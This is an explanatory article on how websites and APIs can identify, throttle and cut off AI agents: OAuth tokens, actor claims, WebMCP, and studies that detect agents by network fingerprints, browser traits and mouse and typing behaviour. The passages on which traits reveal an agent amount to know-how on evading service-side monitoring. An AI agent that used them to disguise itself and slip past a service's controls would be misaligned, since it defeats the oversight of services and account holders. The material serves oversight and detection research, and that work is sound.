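# How online services can see, limit and cut off AI agents that use screens or APIs

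## Two ways for an agent to reach a service

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person as well as answering questions. Many of these tasks, such as ordering from a shop, booking a flight or moving money between bank accounts, take place on a website or app run by someone else. An agent can reach such a service in two ways. An API agent sends structured requests to the service's application programming interface (API), which the service has built for other companies' software to use. A GUI agent uses the ordinary website through its graphical user interface (GUI), reading the page and then clicking and typing as a person would.

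These names describe how an agent works, and a single product may work both ways. Muse, the personal assistant in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), can connect to someone's email with permission to read but not send, and it can also open a browser and fill out forms.

Whether an agent uses an API or a GUI affects how much a service can learn about it, how precisely the service can restrict it, and who decides whether it gets access at all. A shop can refuse to issue credentials for its API, but a GUI agent needs only the customer's login, which the customer can in practice give to any tool.

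Companies are now in dispute over that difference. Meta launched its AI agent Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and promised that it could work across the apps people use every day (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks later, citing security, privacy and transparency, having already asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from the assistant entirely (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Some banks have also been turning agents away, but Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, welcomed Muse.

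Amazon had an earlier dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent. Amazon argued that applications buying on customers' behalf should operate openly and respect a business's decision whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Perplexity replied that people already demand agentic shopping and that the company "demands the right to offer it", as reported in PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents*. Both positions have some merit, because the shop has to deal with whatever happens on its site, and the customer has an account there and may reasonably want to choose the tool that operates it.

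### Who is involved

The account holder is the person or organisation whose account the agent uses. The agent provider is the company that builds or runs the agent, such as Meta, OpenAI or Perplexity. The service is the shop, bank or other site where the agent acts.

Intermediaries stand between the agent and the service. A content delivery network runs servers that receive a website's visitors before the website does, so it can deliver pages quickly and filter out unwanted traffic. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how websites can recognise agents, mentions one such company, Cloudflare, among the defences that sites use against bots. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard carry payments between the cardholder's bank and the shop's, and write the rules for disputed payments. Each intermediary sees only part of what happens. The content delivery network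 handles the visitor's connection directly, while the card network learns the merchant and the amount but nothing about what anyone clicked.

### A coffee grinder, bought through the API

Suppose a customer tells an assistant to buy a coffee grinder for under $80. The assistant finds one for $68 at a shop where the customer has an account.

If the shop has an API for purchases, the assistant can place the order without opening a checkout page. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* lays down how this works when the assistant is ChatGPT. OpenAI's server opens a checkout session by sending the shop's server a short message, which in outline looks like this:

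```
POST /checkout_sessions
Authorization: Bearer [the assistant's API key]
User-Agent: ChatGPT/2.0 (...)
Request-Id: [a number for tracing this request]
Timestamp: [date and time]
Signature: [a signature over the message body]

{ "items": [ { "id": "grinder_12", "quantity": 1 } ] }
```

The API key is a secret string that identifies a registered client to the shop. The shop treats anyone who presents the key as that client, so the agent provider has to guard it. The user-agent string is text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself. Anyone can write anything there, so a careful shop relies on the key and the signature instead.

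The shop replies with the price, the tax, the delivery options and a total. Suppose tax is $5, standard delivery is $5 and express delivery is $12. The order comes to $78 with standard delivery and $85 with express, so the assistant picks standard and sends that choice in another message. It then sends the payment details in a last message. The shop takes the payment through its usual payment processor and creates the order.

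The shop therefore receives a clean record of a purchase by ChatGPT, but not the customer's instruction. The opening message has fields for the buyer, the items and a delivery address, but none for a limit such as "under $80". If the assistant had chosen express delivery, the shop could not have told from that message that anything was wrong.

An API key is also limited because it identifies the agent provider but not the customer the call is for. The shop can treat the order as a guest checkout, but the key alone does not give access to the customer's account, with its saved addresses and past orders. For that, the assistant needs an access token, a short-lived credential that lets one client take specified actions in one account. Services usually issue these tokens through OAuth, a standard whose current version dates from Hardt's *OAuth 2.0* (2012).

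The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a set of published rules for purchases by agents. Its *Identity Linking Capability* applies OAuth to shopping. The assistant sends the customer to the shop's own login page with a list of the permissions it wants. The customer logs in there, without giving the agent provider a password, and approves the permissions. The shop then sends back a code, which the assistant exchanges for a token. Every later request carries the token, and the shop must check that it has not expired, belongs to this client and covers the action.

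A token's scope is the list of actions it permits. Shopify's *Create a buyer-linked token* lists one scope for searching the catalogue and another for managing a checkout, so an assistant that only compares grinders doesn't need permission to buy one. Shopify's ordinary tokens identify only the agent, while its buyer-linked tokens also identify the signed-in customer and expire after 60 minutes.

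The service decides how much each agent can do through such an API. Under Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting*, an agent that gives no identification can search the catalogue and fill a cart, but cannot reach the checkout. An agent that signs its requests can also start a checkout, but needs a token that includes permission to complete the purchase. A customer can therefore have an assistant complete a purchase only if the assistant's provider has obtained such a token.

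### The same grinder, bought through the website

A GUI agent starts from the page that the shop built for people. Kang and colleagues describe three ways in which agents read such pages. Some look at screenshots, and others parse the underlying HTML. Others again use the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, links and fields on a page, which browsers also supply to screen readers for blind users. The agent types "coffee grinder" into the search box, opens a product page, presses the button that adds the grinder to the cart, and works through the checkout with the card that the customer has saved. The message that reaches the shop when the agent presses the cart button might look like this:

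```
POST /cart/add
Cookie: session=[a value the shop set at login]
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; ...) Chrome/...

item=grinder_12&quantity=1
```

The important line is the cookie. Web servers mostly handle each request as if it were the first, but cookies let them maintain a continuous session (van Kesteren and Hofmann, 2026, *Cookies*). When the customer logs in, the shop's server gives the browser a session cookie, a value that the browser sends back with each later request. The shop treats whoever sends that value as the logged-in customer.

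No line in the message shows whether software or a person sent it. The user-agent string could name the agent if the agent's provider chose to include the name, but a GUI agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome will usually send Chrome's string.

The shop instead gets indirect evidence about the visitor. Every page view comes with a network address, a time, a set of headers and details of the encrypted connection that vary from one program to another. A script in the page can also record mouse movements, clicks, scrolling and typing, which the test site built by Kang and colleagues logged to the millisecond. A service can combine these details into a fingerprint and infer what software is visiting, whereas an API client identifies itself with its key.

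### Local and cloud agents

How much a fingerprint reveals depends heavily on where the agent's browser runs.

A cloud agent uses a browser on the agent provider's servers. For example, Meta gives each Muse user a separate virtual machine in the cloud, with its own browser and a store for the user's credentials, and the agent keeps working there after the user closes the app. To buy the grinder, the remote browser has to log in to the shop itself, using a password that the customer has either stored or types in. The shop then issues a new session cookie to an unfamiliar browser with a data-centre address and a fingerprint that probably resembles those of many other Muse users. A fraud department has reason to be wary of this pattern, because a thief with a stolen password can produce much the same pattern.

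A local agent runs in the customer's own browser or on their computer, as Perplexity's does in Comet. Its requests come from the customer's home IP address and carry cookies from earlier visits, quite possibly including a session cookie from when the customer logged in by hand. The browser's technical traits are also the ones the shop already associates with this customer. The agent may send the page to its provider's servers for the model to read, but that traffic doesn't pass through the shop. The shop therefore has little except the agent's behaviour on the page by which to detect it.

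A US appeals court's ruling on Amazon's complaint against Comet depended on the details of how the user, agent and website interacted. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses this point and warns against reading the ruling as protection for all agents.

API agents also make it hard for a service to tell where the customer is, because their calls commonly come from the agent provider's servers. The service can solve this by requiring the agent to supply the missing information. Shopify, for example, requires every agent that holds a token to state the customer's network address when it calls a shop's tools. If no customer is present, as when the agent runs a scheduled job overnight, the agent has no valid address to give and the call fails. This rule would block an API assistant told to wait for the grinder to go on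 sale, but it wouldn't affect a cloud agent working through the shop's web pages.

### Seeing, throttling and revoking

Oversight of an agent, from the service's side, comes down to three powers.

To see what an agent does, a service has to know which software acted and for whom. An access token linked to the customer identifies both, whereas an API key identifies only the software and a session cookie identifies only the customer's account. The agent's user may have better records than the shop does. Meta, for example, promises Muse's users a complete trail of what the agent has done and plans to do, but the shop has only its own logs.

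Throttling means slowing the agent down, normally with a rate limit, which caps the number of requests a client can make in a given time. A client that exceeds the cap gets an error instead of an answer, often with the number of seconds it should wait. An assistant buying one grinder makes a few dozen requests at most, so no sensible cap would affect it. Throttling matters when an assistant checks the price every few seconds for a week, or when a hundred thousand assistants check it on the morning of a sale. To apply a cap, the service needs a unit to count requests by. Shopify counts requests to its shared product catalogue by registered client if the agent has identified itself, and by network address if it hasn't. An address is a poor unit because a whole household or office may share one.

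Revoking means ending the agent's access without ending anyone else's. Customers who share their password cannot do this. According to IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft revision of the standard, they can shut out one third party only by changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. Tokens avoid this problem. Under UCP's rules, a shop must let an agent provider cancel a customer's link and must then immediately refuse every access token that came from it, while the customer's own login keeps working. If the shop cancels the provider's API key instead, the assistant stops working for all of the provider's customers.

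To cut off a GUI agent, the shop has to cancel a session cookie. A cloud agent has its own session, which the shop can end separately from the customer's if it can identify it. A local agent may share the customer's cookie. If the shop cancels that cookie, the customer has to log in again, which also lets the agent back in.

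## What each way leaves in the service's logs

Suppose that a week after the coffee grinder arrives, the customer tells the shop they never ordered it. The shop checks its log, the file where its servers record each request they handle. The table shows what a careful shop could have recorded when the agent confirmed the order. The values are fictional, and shops differ in how many of these fields they keep.

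| Field | Order through the API | Order through the website |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 | 14:02:11 |
| Network address | The agent provider's server | The customer's home (local agent) or a data centre (cloud agent) |
| Software | Registered client `assistant-42` | `Mozilla/5.0 ... Chrome/...`, unverified |
| Credential | Access token no. 9031 | Session cookie no. 5517 |
| Account | `customer-1187` | `customer-1187` |
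| Permission | Scope `checkout` | Whatever the customer can do when logged in |
| Request | Complete checkout session 51 | Submit the form on the checkout page |
| Parameters | `grinder_12`, quantity 1, standard delivery, $78 | `grinder_12`, quantity 1, standard delivery, $78 |
| Result | Order 3306 created | Order 3306 created, confirmation page sent |

The log holds reference numbers for the token and cookie instead of their secret values, because anyone who found a live token in a log could use it.

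Both records identify the account and the order equally well, but they differ most on which software placed the order. The API client registered with the shop and presented a credential to prove it. For the web order, the shop has only the user-agent string, which is the browser's description of itself. An agent provider may have a reason to leave its agent out of that description. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to give its Comet assistant an identifying user-agent string, which would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. Amazon can log the browser's requests, but not the screenshots that the assistant sends to Perplexity's servers or the instructions it receives in return. A shop in that position can try to estimate from the traits of the visit how likely it is that an agent was involved, but the estimate doesn't identify the agent.

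If the customer approved `assistant-42` on the shop's own login page in November, the shop can also look up that approval and show the customer what it covered. A login leaves no record of what the customer allowed an agent to do. The same cookie lets its holder buy a grinder, change the delivery address or read five years of past orders.

The website's log can be better than the API's for reconstructing how the purchase came about. An API agent can fetch a list of grinders in one call and compare them on its provider's servers, where the shop can't see the comparison. A GUI agent has to open the pages, so the website's log records which grinders it looked at, in what order, and whether it opened the returns policy. That record may be more useful than the API's if the customer complains about getting the wrong model.

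### One token for the customer and the agent

The web record is ambiguous because the agent and the customer share one identity. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a published internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation, meaning that the agent has the customer's rights and the service cannot tell the two apart. Impersonation in this sense need not involve deceit, since a GUI agent with a borrowed session cookie impersonates the customer even if the customer asked it to. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the service knows that it is acting for the customer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes browser agents as impersonating users and recommends moving them to delegation.

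Token exchange is one way to do that. The agent's software sends two tokens to the shop's authorization server, the machine that issues credentials. The subject token represents the customer and the actor token represents the agent. The server checks both, and can then issue a new token that contains both identities. A token travels as a long encoded string. Decoded, the one for the grinder might look like this:

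```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://api.shop.example",
  "exp": 1796137200,
  "scope": "checkout",
  "client_id": "assistant-42",
  "sub": "customer-1187",
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent-7" }
}
```

Each line is a claim. The first three give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. `sub` identifies the customer (the subject), `act` identifies the agent (the actor), and `client_id` identifies the registered client that requested the token. Issuers typically sign such tokens so the shop can detect any alteration.

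A shop that supports this standard may still not have the agent's name in its log. The authorization server decides whether to issue a token that identifies both the customer and the agent. If the client sends only the customer's token, delegation is impossible, and the new token identifies the customer alone. The customer's token can also include an optional claim, `may_act`, identifying who may act for the customer, so that the server can check this before it makes the exchange.

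The actor claim is useful when one client runs many agents, because an ordinary OAuth token leads the shop only to the client and the account. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, proposed including the individual agent in the customer's approval step. The client names the agent seeking access in a field called `requested_actor`. After the customer approves, the agent authenticates itself with its own token while the client exchanges the approval code for an access token. That access token's claims record the customer, the client application and the agent. The draft expired on 26 February 2026 without becoming a standard.

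In a later draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token, or to classify what kind of entity the actor is. McGuinness points out elsewhere that even the `sub` claim may stand for the user who authorized access, a program working on its own account, or an AI agent working for someone else. A shop that assumes `sub` always means the customer could therefore log an agent's name as the customer's.

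*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) identifies each running copy of an agent with existing OAuth mechanisms instead of new claims. The draft does not cover audit stores, which it treats as an operational matter. So even if the IETF settles on a token format, each service will still have to decide whether to copy the actor into its log and how long to keep that record.

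### Proposals for agent identifiers

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the agent has permission for the specific action. The API record in the table does well on the user and the permission, but it doesn't show that the client is an AI agent. The name `assistant-42` identifies the client that called, which could be an ordinary shopping app with no AI in it.

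The same proposal holds that people could delegate to an agent much as they already let a calendar application read their appointments. *AI Identity* (2026) is less optimistic about leaving OAuth as it is, because OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that permission passes directly from one client to one service. An assistant that works overnight, or hands part of its task to another agent, breaks those assumptions. Developers then tend to let the agent reuse the customer's token or give it a broad, permanent API key. The shop can't identify the agent if it reuses the token, or the customer if the agent uses the key.

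A name in the actor claim is also of little use unless the shop can find out who is responsible for the agent. If `shopping-agent-7` orders four hundred grinders, the shop needs someone to call. One solution from earlier work, which *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises, is to give each instance of an AI system an identifier that links it to an accountable party.

*Provable Authority* also proposes a design for organisations in which agents and human staff are subject to the same rules. For example, an office might allow $500 a day for kitchen equipment, whoever orders it. When an agent tries to buy a $78 grinder, the system looks up the agent's authority in the organisation's current record, checks that the supporting evidence is still fresh, and reserves $78 of the daily limit. It issues a single-use credential only after completing these steps. The system reserves the money in one indivisible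 step, so two agents ordering at the same moment cannot both spend the last $100.

This would settle far more than a scope does, because the `checkout` scope covers both a grinder and a $3,000 espresso machine. But somebody has to maintain the record, which a company with a purchasing department may well do but a person buying one grinder almost certainly won't.

### Where the API record goes wrong

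APIs make attribution much easier, but an API record can be wrong, and the error may be hard to notice because the record looks definite.

Stolen credentials are the clearest case. An API key works for anyone who has a copy, and so does a bearer token, the common kind of access token. If a developer at the agent provider leaves the key in a shared file and a thief finds it, the shop's log will show `assistant-42` for both the thief's orders and the genuine ones. Similarly, if two teams share a key, nobody can later establish which of them placed an order. Jones and colleagues also warn that anyone holding a compromised token can exchange it for others if the authorization server does not make clients authenticate themselves.

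*AI Identity* describes one partial remedy, a vault that keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only a reference to them, so the agent has no secret to leak. Kumar proposes another, in which services issue sender-constrained tokens that work only for the client that received them. Signed requests, in which the client signs each message with a private key, use a similar idea.

A single client can cover many agents. Suppose `assistant-42` serves a million customers, and the shop notices that 3% of the client's orders are returned as mistakes. One faulty version of the agent may be responsible for all of them, but the shop can't tell from the log. It can complain to the agent provider about the whole client, or block the client and lose the 97% of orders that go well too. A token tied to the account links each order to one customer, but it doesn't distinguish between two agents that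 the customer runs through the same provider.

Intermediate software makes agents harder to identify in the logs. Many agents work through a tool server, a program that offers ready-made actions and carries them out on other services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for such servers. If the agent asks a tool server to order the grinder, and the server calls the shop with its own credential, the shop's logs show the tool server as the client and don't show the agent.

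Token exchange has a provision for this, in which one actor claim sits inside another:

```
"sub": "customer-1187",
"act": {
  "sub": "tool-server-3",
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-agent-7" }
}
```

The outer actor is the one making the request, and the inner actor is the one that acted before it. The shop can log the whole chain, but under the standard the inner actors are for information only, and the shop must ignore them when it decides whether to allow a request. A shop that trusts `tool-server-3` but has had trouble with `shopping-agent-7` can see the agent in the token, and must not refuse the order because that agent was involved.

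The chain may also arrive incomplete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain as it passes between several parties. They define six profiles, including ones that disclose the full chain, a subset of it, or the actor alone. A shop would presumably want full disclosure, while a tool server might prefer not to reveal whose agents use it. The shop can also lose track of the agent internally, since one order may pass through separate systems for stock, payment and delivery. Raut has drafted an extension that would carry the agent's identity through all of them in an actor claim. The lack of a standard format for these chains is holding back adoption by businesses, according to the US standards agency NIST and the industry guidelines that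 *AI Identity* cites.

Even a complete chain doesn't record what the customer asked for. An $85 order with express delivery would have broken the customer's limit, yet the API record would show a genuine client, a valid token and a scope that covered the purchase. Two IETF drafts try to fill this gap. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) includes evidence of the user's consent, and the Agent Authorization Profile defines claims for the agent's task and for human oversight. Payment companies have a related tool called a mandate, a signed record of what the customer allowed.

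Such a field would only be as reliable as whoever fills it in. If the agent misheard "under $80" as "under $90" and wrote that into the token, the log would contain the same mistake.

Customers may also have good reasons to keep their instructions from the shop. For example, a buyer who authorizes an agent to pay up to $120 for a grinder if necessary wouldn't want the seller to know that limit. Jones and colleagues advise services to put only the minimum necessary data in a token, and note that the token may represent the user by a pseudonym. An actor claim could likewise identify the agent by a stable code that the shop can trace to an accountable company when something goes wrong. The shop could still use the code to block the agent, though, so an agent provider with Perplexity's concerns would have little reason to supply it.

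### Web pages that offer tools to an agent

WebMCP, a proposed web standard, falls between using a screen and using an API. A web page that uses it gives the agent a list of named functions, called tools, so the agent doesn't have to work out what each button does. Chrome for Developers (2026) describes a public trial that began with Chrome 149 and notes that the design is mainly for local browsing with a person involved. Lumar, a company that checks websites for such features, reports in *WebMCP* that almost no publisher has shipped it.

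A shop might register a tool named `add_to_cart`, with a description and inputs for the item and quantity. A local agent that reads the page's list of tools can call it with `grinder_12` and `1`. The browser then runs the shop's function inside the open page. Angie Jones (2026) explains in *Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP* that this function uses the customer's active session. The server therefore gets the usual session cookie and no separate credential for the agent. It should run the same checks on the result as it would for a click.

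The page learns very little about who called. In Chrome's version, which Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, document as of late November 2026, the shop's function starts like this:

```
execute: async ({ item, quantity }, { signal }) => { ... }
```

The function's first argument holds the inputs, and the second holds a signal that lets the user or the agent cancel the task. Neither identifies the agent, its provider or the model behind it. In an April 2026 copy of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, the function did receive an object representing the calling agent, but the page could use that object only to request input from the user.

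A call to a tool does not prove that an agent was involved, because a page can also run its own tools. WebMCP has a second version, for ordinary web forms, that lets the page check whether an agent was involved. When an agent triggers the form, the browser sets a value called `agentInvoked` to true, according to *Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026). A separate event gives the page the name of the tool, but not the name of the agent. These values stay inside the page unless the shop writes a script to send them to its log. The shop also can't verify them, because the page runs on a computer that the customer controls. The form version's future is uncertain. Chrome still documents it, but the draft specification of 24 November 2026 no longer covers it, as Lumar notes.

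For the grinder, WebMCP would give the shop a clearer record of the action, with a tool name and structured parameters much like those of an API call. It would add nothing to the permission row. A shop can mark a tool as consequential, which allows the browser or the agent to ask the customer for confirmation before buying anything, but the shop depends on the browser or the agent to heed the mark. With an OAuth scope, the shop's own server refuses any request that falls outside the scope.

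The group that writes the specification has discussed control and identity. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records that Alex Nahas proposed an "agent allowlist" at the group's February meeting. A company could use one to let its own browser extension call the tools on its pages while blocking the browser's built-in agent, for instance for legal reasons. Dominic Farolino, an editor of the specification, asked how enforceable this would be, since the scripts involved all run as part of the same page. The group agreed to collect use cases.

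Sites also need this information to know which agents to test their pages with. Yoav Weiss raised this at the W3C group's meeting on August 20 and suggested that it might take something like a user-agent string for agents. Weiss described the mechanism as "disconnected from session", so a shop could presumably use it to count visitors who came with a particular assistant, but not to find out which assistant made a particular purchase.

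## Telling an agent from a person by its traces

If an agent doesn't identify itself, the shop can still compare the visit's fingerprint with those of known agents. One part of the fingerprint, the IP address, reaches the shop within milliseconds but reveals almost nothing about an agent in the customer's own browser. Other parts, such as typing and mouse movement, reveal much more, but the agent may have already ordered the coffee grinder by the time the shop has seen enough of them.

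### The address and the handshake

The network address arrives with the first packet of data. The shop can look up who runs that network, roughly where it is, and whether a reputation service has linked it to abuse.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, measured how much each layer reveals. They built nine websites with different defences and one with none, and sent 12 tools to them: three simple scrapers, three frameworks for scripting a browser, and six AI agents. The final data covered 1,383 visits, including 40 that the researchers made by hand. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify the tool or person behind each visit. It was right about 60% of the time when it had only the address and the network's owner.

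Cloud agents were easier to recognise by IP address. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always connected through Cloudflare's infrastructure, and a reputation service classed 88% of its addresses as belonging to a hosting company. Such an address is a reason to suspect an agent but doesn't prove that the visitor is one, because people using a VPN often connect from data centres too.

A local agent uses the customer's own connection, so it also benefits from any good reputation the address has built up over years of logins and payments. Fayolle and colleagues point out that more data wouldn't help the shop spot such an agent, because an address identifies a network and not the program using it.

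The TLS handshake comes next. TLS is the encryption that protects web traffic, and a browser starts it by sending a message that lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports. The shop receives this list before the visitor has asked for a page. Different programs send different lists, and a widely used tool called JA4 condenses each list into a short code. These are two of the 21 codes that the researchers recorded:

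```
t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_d8a2da3f94cd    Chrome, used by a person or by a local agent
t13d2812h2_a01be8c064b6_ef4b9b248d72    ChatGPT Agent
```

The first part of each code is readable. In the upper code, `t` stands for TCP, the usual way of carrying web traffic, and `13` for TLS version 1.3. The `d` means the browser named the domain it wanted. The browser offered 15 encryption methods and 16 extensions, and proposed using HTTP/2 (`h2`). The other two parts are hashes, which are strings computed from the contents of the lists of encryption methods and extensions.

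ChatGPT Agent's browser offered 28 encryption methods and 12 extensions in its TLS handshake. No other tool in the study produced the same JA4 code, so the classifier could identify it from the handshake alone. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that operates the customer's existing Chrome, so it produced the same codes as Chrome does when a person uses it. The classifier was right only 45% of the time using JA4 alone and 81% of the time using both IP address and handshake. Most of its remaining mistakes were among the local tools.

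A handshake may also reveal more about the computer than about the agent. Kang and colleagues found that six agents fell into two groups by the order in which they listed their encryption methods. They think the order depends on whether the machine has hardware for one of those methods. If so, a provider could move its agent from one group to the other by renting different servers.

### Headers and browser traits

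Every request includes headers, such as the user-agent string, the visitor's preferred languages and the kind of file the browser is asking for. A shop can check whether these are consistent with each other. In tests by Kang and colleagues, 89% of the requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent, had a combination of headers that a real browser wouldn't produce. Four of the six agents tested almost never stated a preferred language and usually named HeadlessChrome, a form of Chrome that runs without a visible window.

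This evidence applies best to agents that run in a browser set up for automation. In the French study, Claude for Chrome and OpenClaw, another local agent, used ordinary Chrome and sent the name and version of the browser on the computer they ran on. Unusually, ChatGPT Agent also voluntarily identified itself by signing its requests.

The shop can examine the browser's traits only after its page loads, when a script in the page reads details such as the screen size, the installed fonts and the number of processor cores. In the French tests, only ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels together with 13 cores. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded the same two values in a separate study at the University of California, Davis, so these traits aren't specific to one test site. The French classifier was right 93% of the time with browser traits alone, and 99.3%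 of the time with the address and handshake added.

Wang and colleagues got a weaker result from browser traits. They ran seven agents 1,000 times each on a site where visitors booked a flight, shopped, or replied in a forum, and recorded 546 sessions by 56 students doing the same tasks. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of sessions labelled as a given agent that came from it) and recall (the share of that agent's sessions that the classifier found). A perfect F1 is 1. Browser traits alone gave an F1 of 0.82, mainly because three local agents looked identical when they ran on the same Mac. OpenAI's Atlas ran only on that Mac, so the classifier learned to label every visit with the Mac's fingerprint as Atlas, including visits by Claude for Chrome and Browser Use.

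No student in the study had the same browser fingerprint as an agent, but the students used their own computers and the local agents used the laboratory's. Wang and colleagues warn that this result doesn't rule out overlap in practice. In a real shop, fingerprints probably would overlap, because a local agent shares the customer's computer.

### Mouse, keyboard and timing

Behaviour is therefore the best evidence about a local agent. In the Davis study, students moved the mouse along a continuous path between clicks, while all seven agents produced mouse events only when they clicked, with the pointer jumping straight to its target. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, averaged 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes and Skyvern 9.5, far less than any person. Other agents pasted their text or filled a whole field at once. Agents also scrolled in jumps, while people scrolled smoothly and for varying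 lengths of time. A classifier using only such behaviour reached an F1 of 0.9994, and adding browser traits eliminated its remaining errors.

Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* The software that drives most of these browsers issues a click as a command, without the stream of small movements that a physical mouse sends as the pointer moves to a button. The detector therefore recognises the automation software, not an AI's reasoning. It could miss an agent that operates the browser differently and could flag a person whose software issues clicks as commands.

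Behaviour also distinguished agents whose network traffic looked alike. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each through a set of test pages, and had 30 people and three traditional crawlers visit the same site. Their classifier used 200 decision trees, each of which sorts visits by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a visit involved more than a certain number of key presses. It never recognised Gemini from handshakes alone or headers alone, as Gemini's network traffic was almost identical to that of Claude and ChatGPT. With behavioural data, it correctly labelled every visit by an agent or a person. This test excluded the crawlers because they don't run the scripts that record behaviour.

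The test site partly explains the perfect result. Four of the six agents skipped the last test page in all 30 runs, whereas the human participants' instructions covered all seven pages. The classifier's inputs included which pages a visitor had opened, so it could have separated these four agents from people by the missing page, a clue that a shop would not have. All 30 people also used the researchers' own laptop, so a classifier could learn to recognise that laptop rather than human visitors in general. When the researchers removed features that might identify the machine, the F1 for recognising people by handshake fell from 0.97 to 0.84, though the combined result stayed perfect because it also used behaviour.

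Evidence from behaviour takes time to accumulate. After three requests, often fewer than a single page needs to load, the combined classifier's F1 was just over 0.6. The classifier in the Davis study stopped improving after about one minute when it used browser traits and behaviour together, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone, by which time most of the agents had finished their tasks. A shop could still hold a suspicious grinder order before shipping it, but a bank that pays out immediately would have less time to react.

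Behaviour can also reveal which language model is operating an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models search and shopping tasks on the live Wikipedia and Amazon sites, and recorded their clicks, scrolls, key presses and pauses. The F1 score for identifying a model ranged from 0.45 for the least recognisable model on one set of tasks to 0.96 for the most recognisable on another. The length and variability of the pauses were the most useful for identification. Averaged over all tasks and models, the F1 score rose from 0.27 after 10 recorded events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

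These results depend heavily on the harness, the software that turns the model's decisions into clicks. A classifier trained on one harness was little better than guessing on another, although training on both brought the F1 score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. The results also depend on the site already knowing that its visitor is an agent, so they don't show that a shop could tell a model from a customer.

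Account holders have reason to worry about sites being able to identify which model runs an agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues note that a site could use this ability to refuse one company's models for competitive reasons. A malicious site could choose an attack known to work on a particular model.

### What the tests leave out

A detector trained on one kind of task can do much worse on another. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. Using behaviour alone, its F1 score fell to 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 on the shop and 0.63 on the flight booking. Adding browser traits raised the score to between 0.93 and 0.97, but it helped that the agents were still running on the same few machines. A shop wouldn't have that advantage in detecting an agent on a customer's own computer.

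The classifiers also work from a fixed list. The one from Davis has to label each visitor as one of seven agents or as a person, so it has no correct label for an eighth agent. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried to recognise unfamiliar models by leaving one out of the training each time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores for most models were above 0.6, and the highest was 0.84. The score for one model was only 0.38 on the shopping tasks, although that model was the easiest to recognise when the classifier had been trained on it.

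Agent software also changes quickly. ChatGPT Agent's browser traits changed during the Davis measurements, and several tools changed noticeably during the French group's four-month study. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on later versions of the agents. A shop that relied on a classifier like this would have to keep collecting examples and retraining it, or pay a security company to do so.

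Many existing detectors are also weak because they recognise only people and bots. Choudhary and colleagues trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human. After the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors identified every agent session with no false alarms. However, the human sessions came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent was filling in forms, reading articles and logging in, so the detectors may have partly learned to tell those activities apart.

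### Why most alarms can be false

In the same study, a detector that used only the straightness of the cursor's path labelled every visitor an agent. It therefore caught every agent, but its precision was 0.33 because only a third of the test sessions came from agents. On a site where one session in 250 came from an agent, its precision would be 0.004.

Precision therefore depends on who visits the site as well as on the quality of the detector:

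```
                       agents' share × detection rate
precision = ----------------------------------------------------------------------
            agents' share × detection rate + people's share × false-alarm rate
```

Suppose that agents account for 0.4% of a shop's sessions, though the real share will vary from site to site, and that the shop's detector catches 99% of agent sessions and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Out of 100,000 sessions, the detector flags 396 of the 400 agent sessions and 996 of the 99,600 human sessions. Only about 28% of the flagged sessions come from agents.

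| Sessions by agents | False-alarm rate | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flagged sessions that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1% | 396 | 996 | 28% |
| 0.4% | 0.1% | 396 | about 100 | 80% |
| 4% | 1% | 3,960 | 960 | 80% |

The second row shows the effect of cutting false alarms to a tenth, and the third shows the effect of agents becoming ten times as common while the detector stays the same. Catching the last 1% of agents would make almost no difference to either problem.

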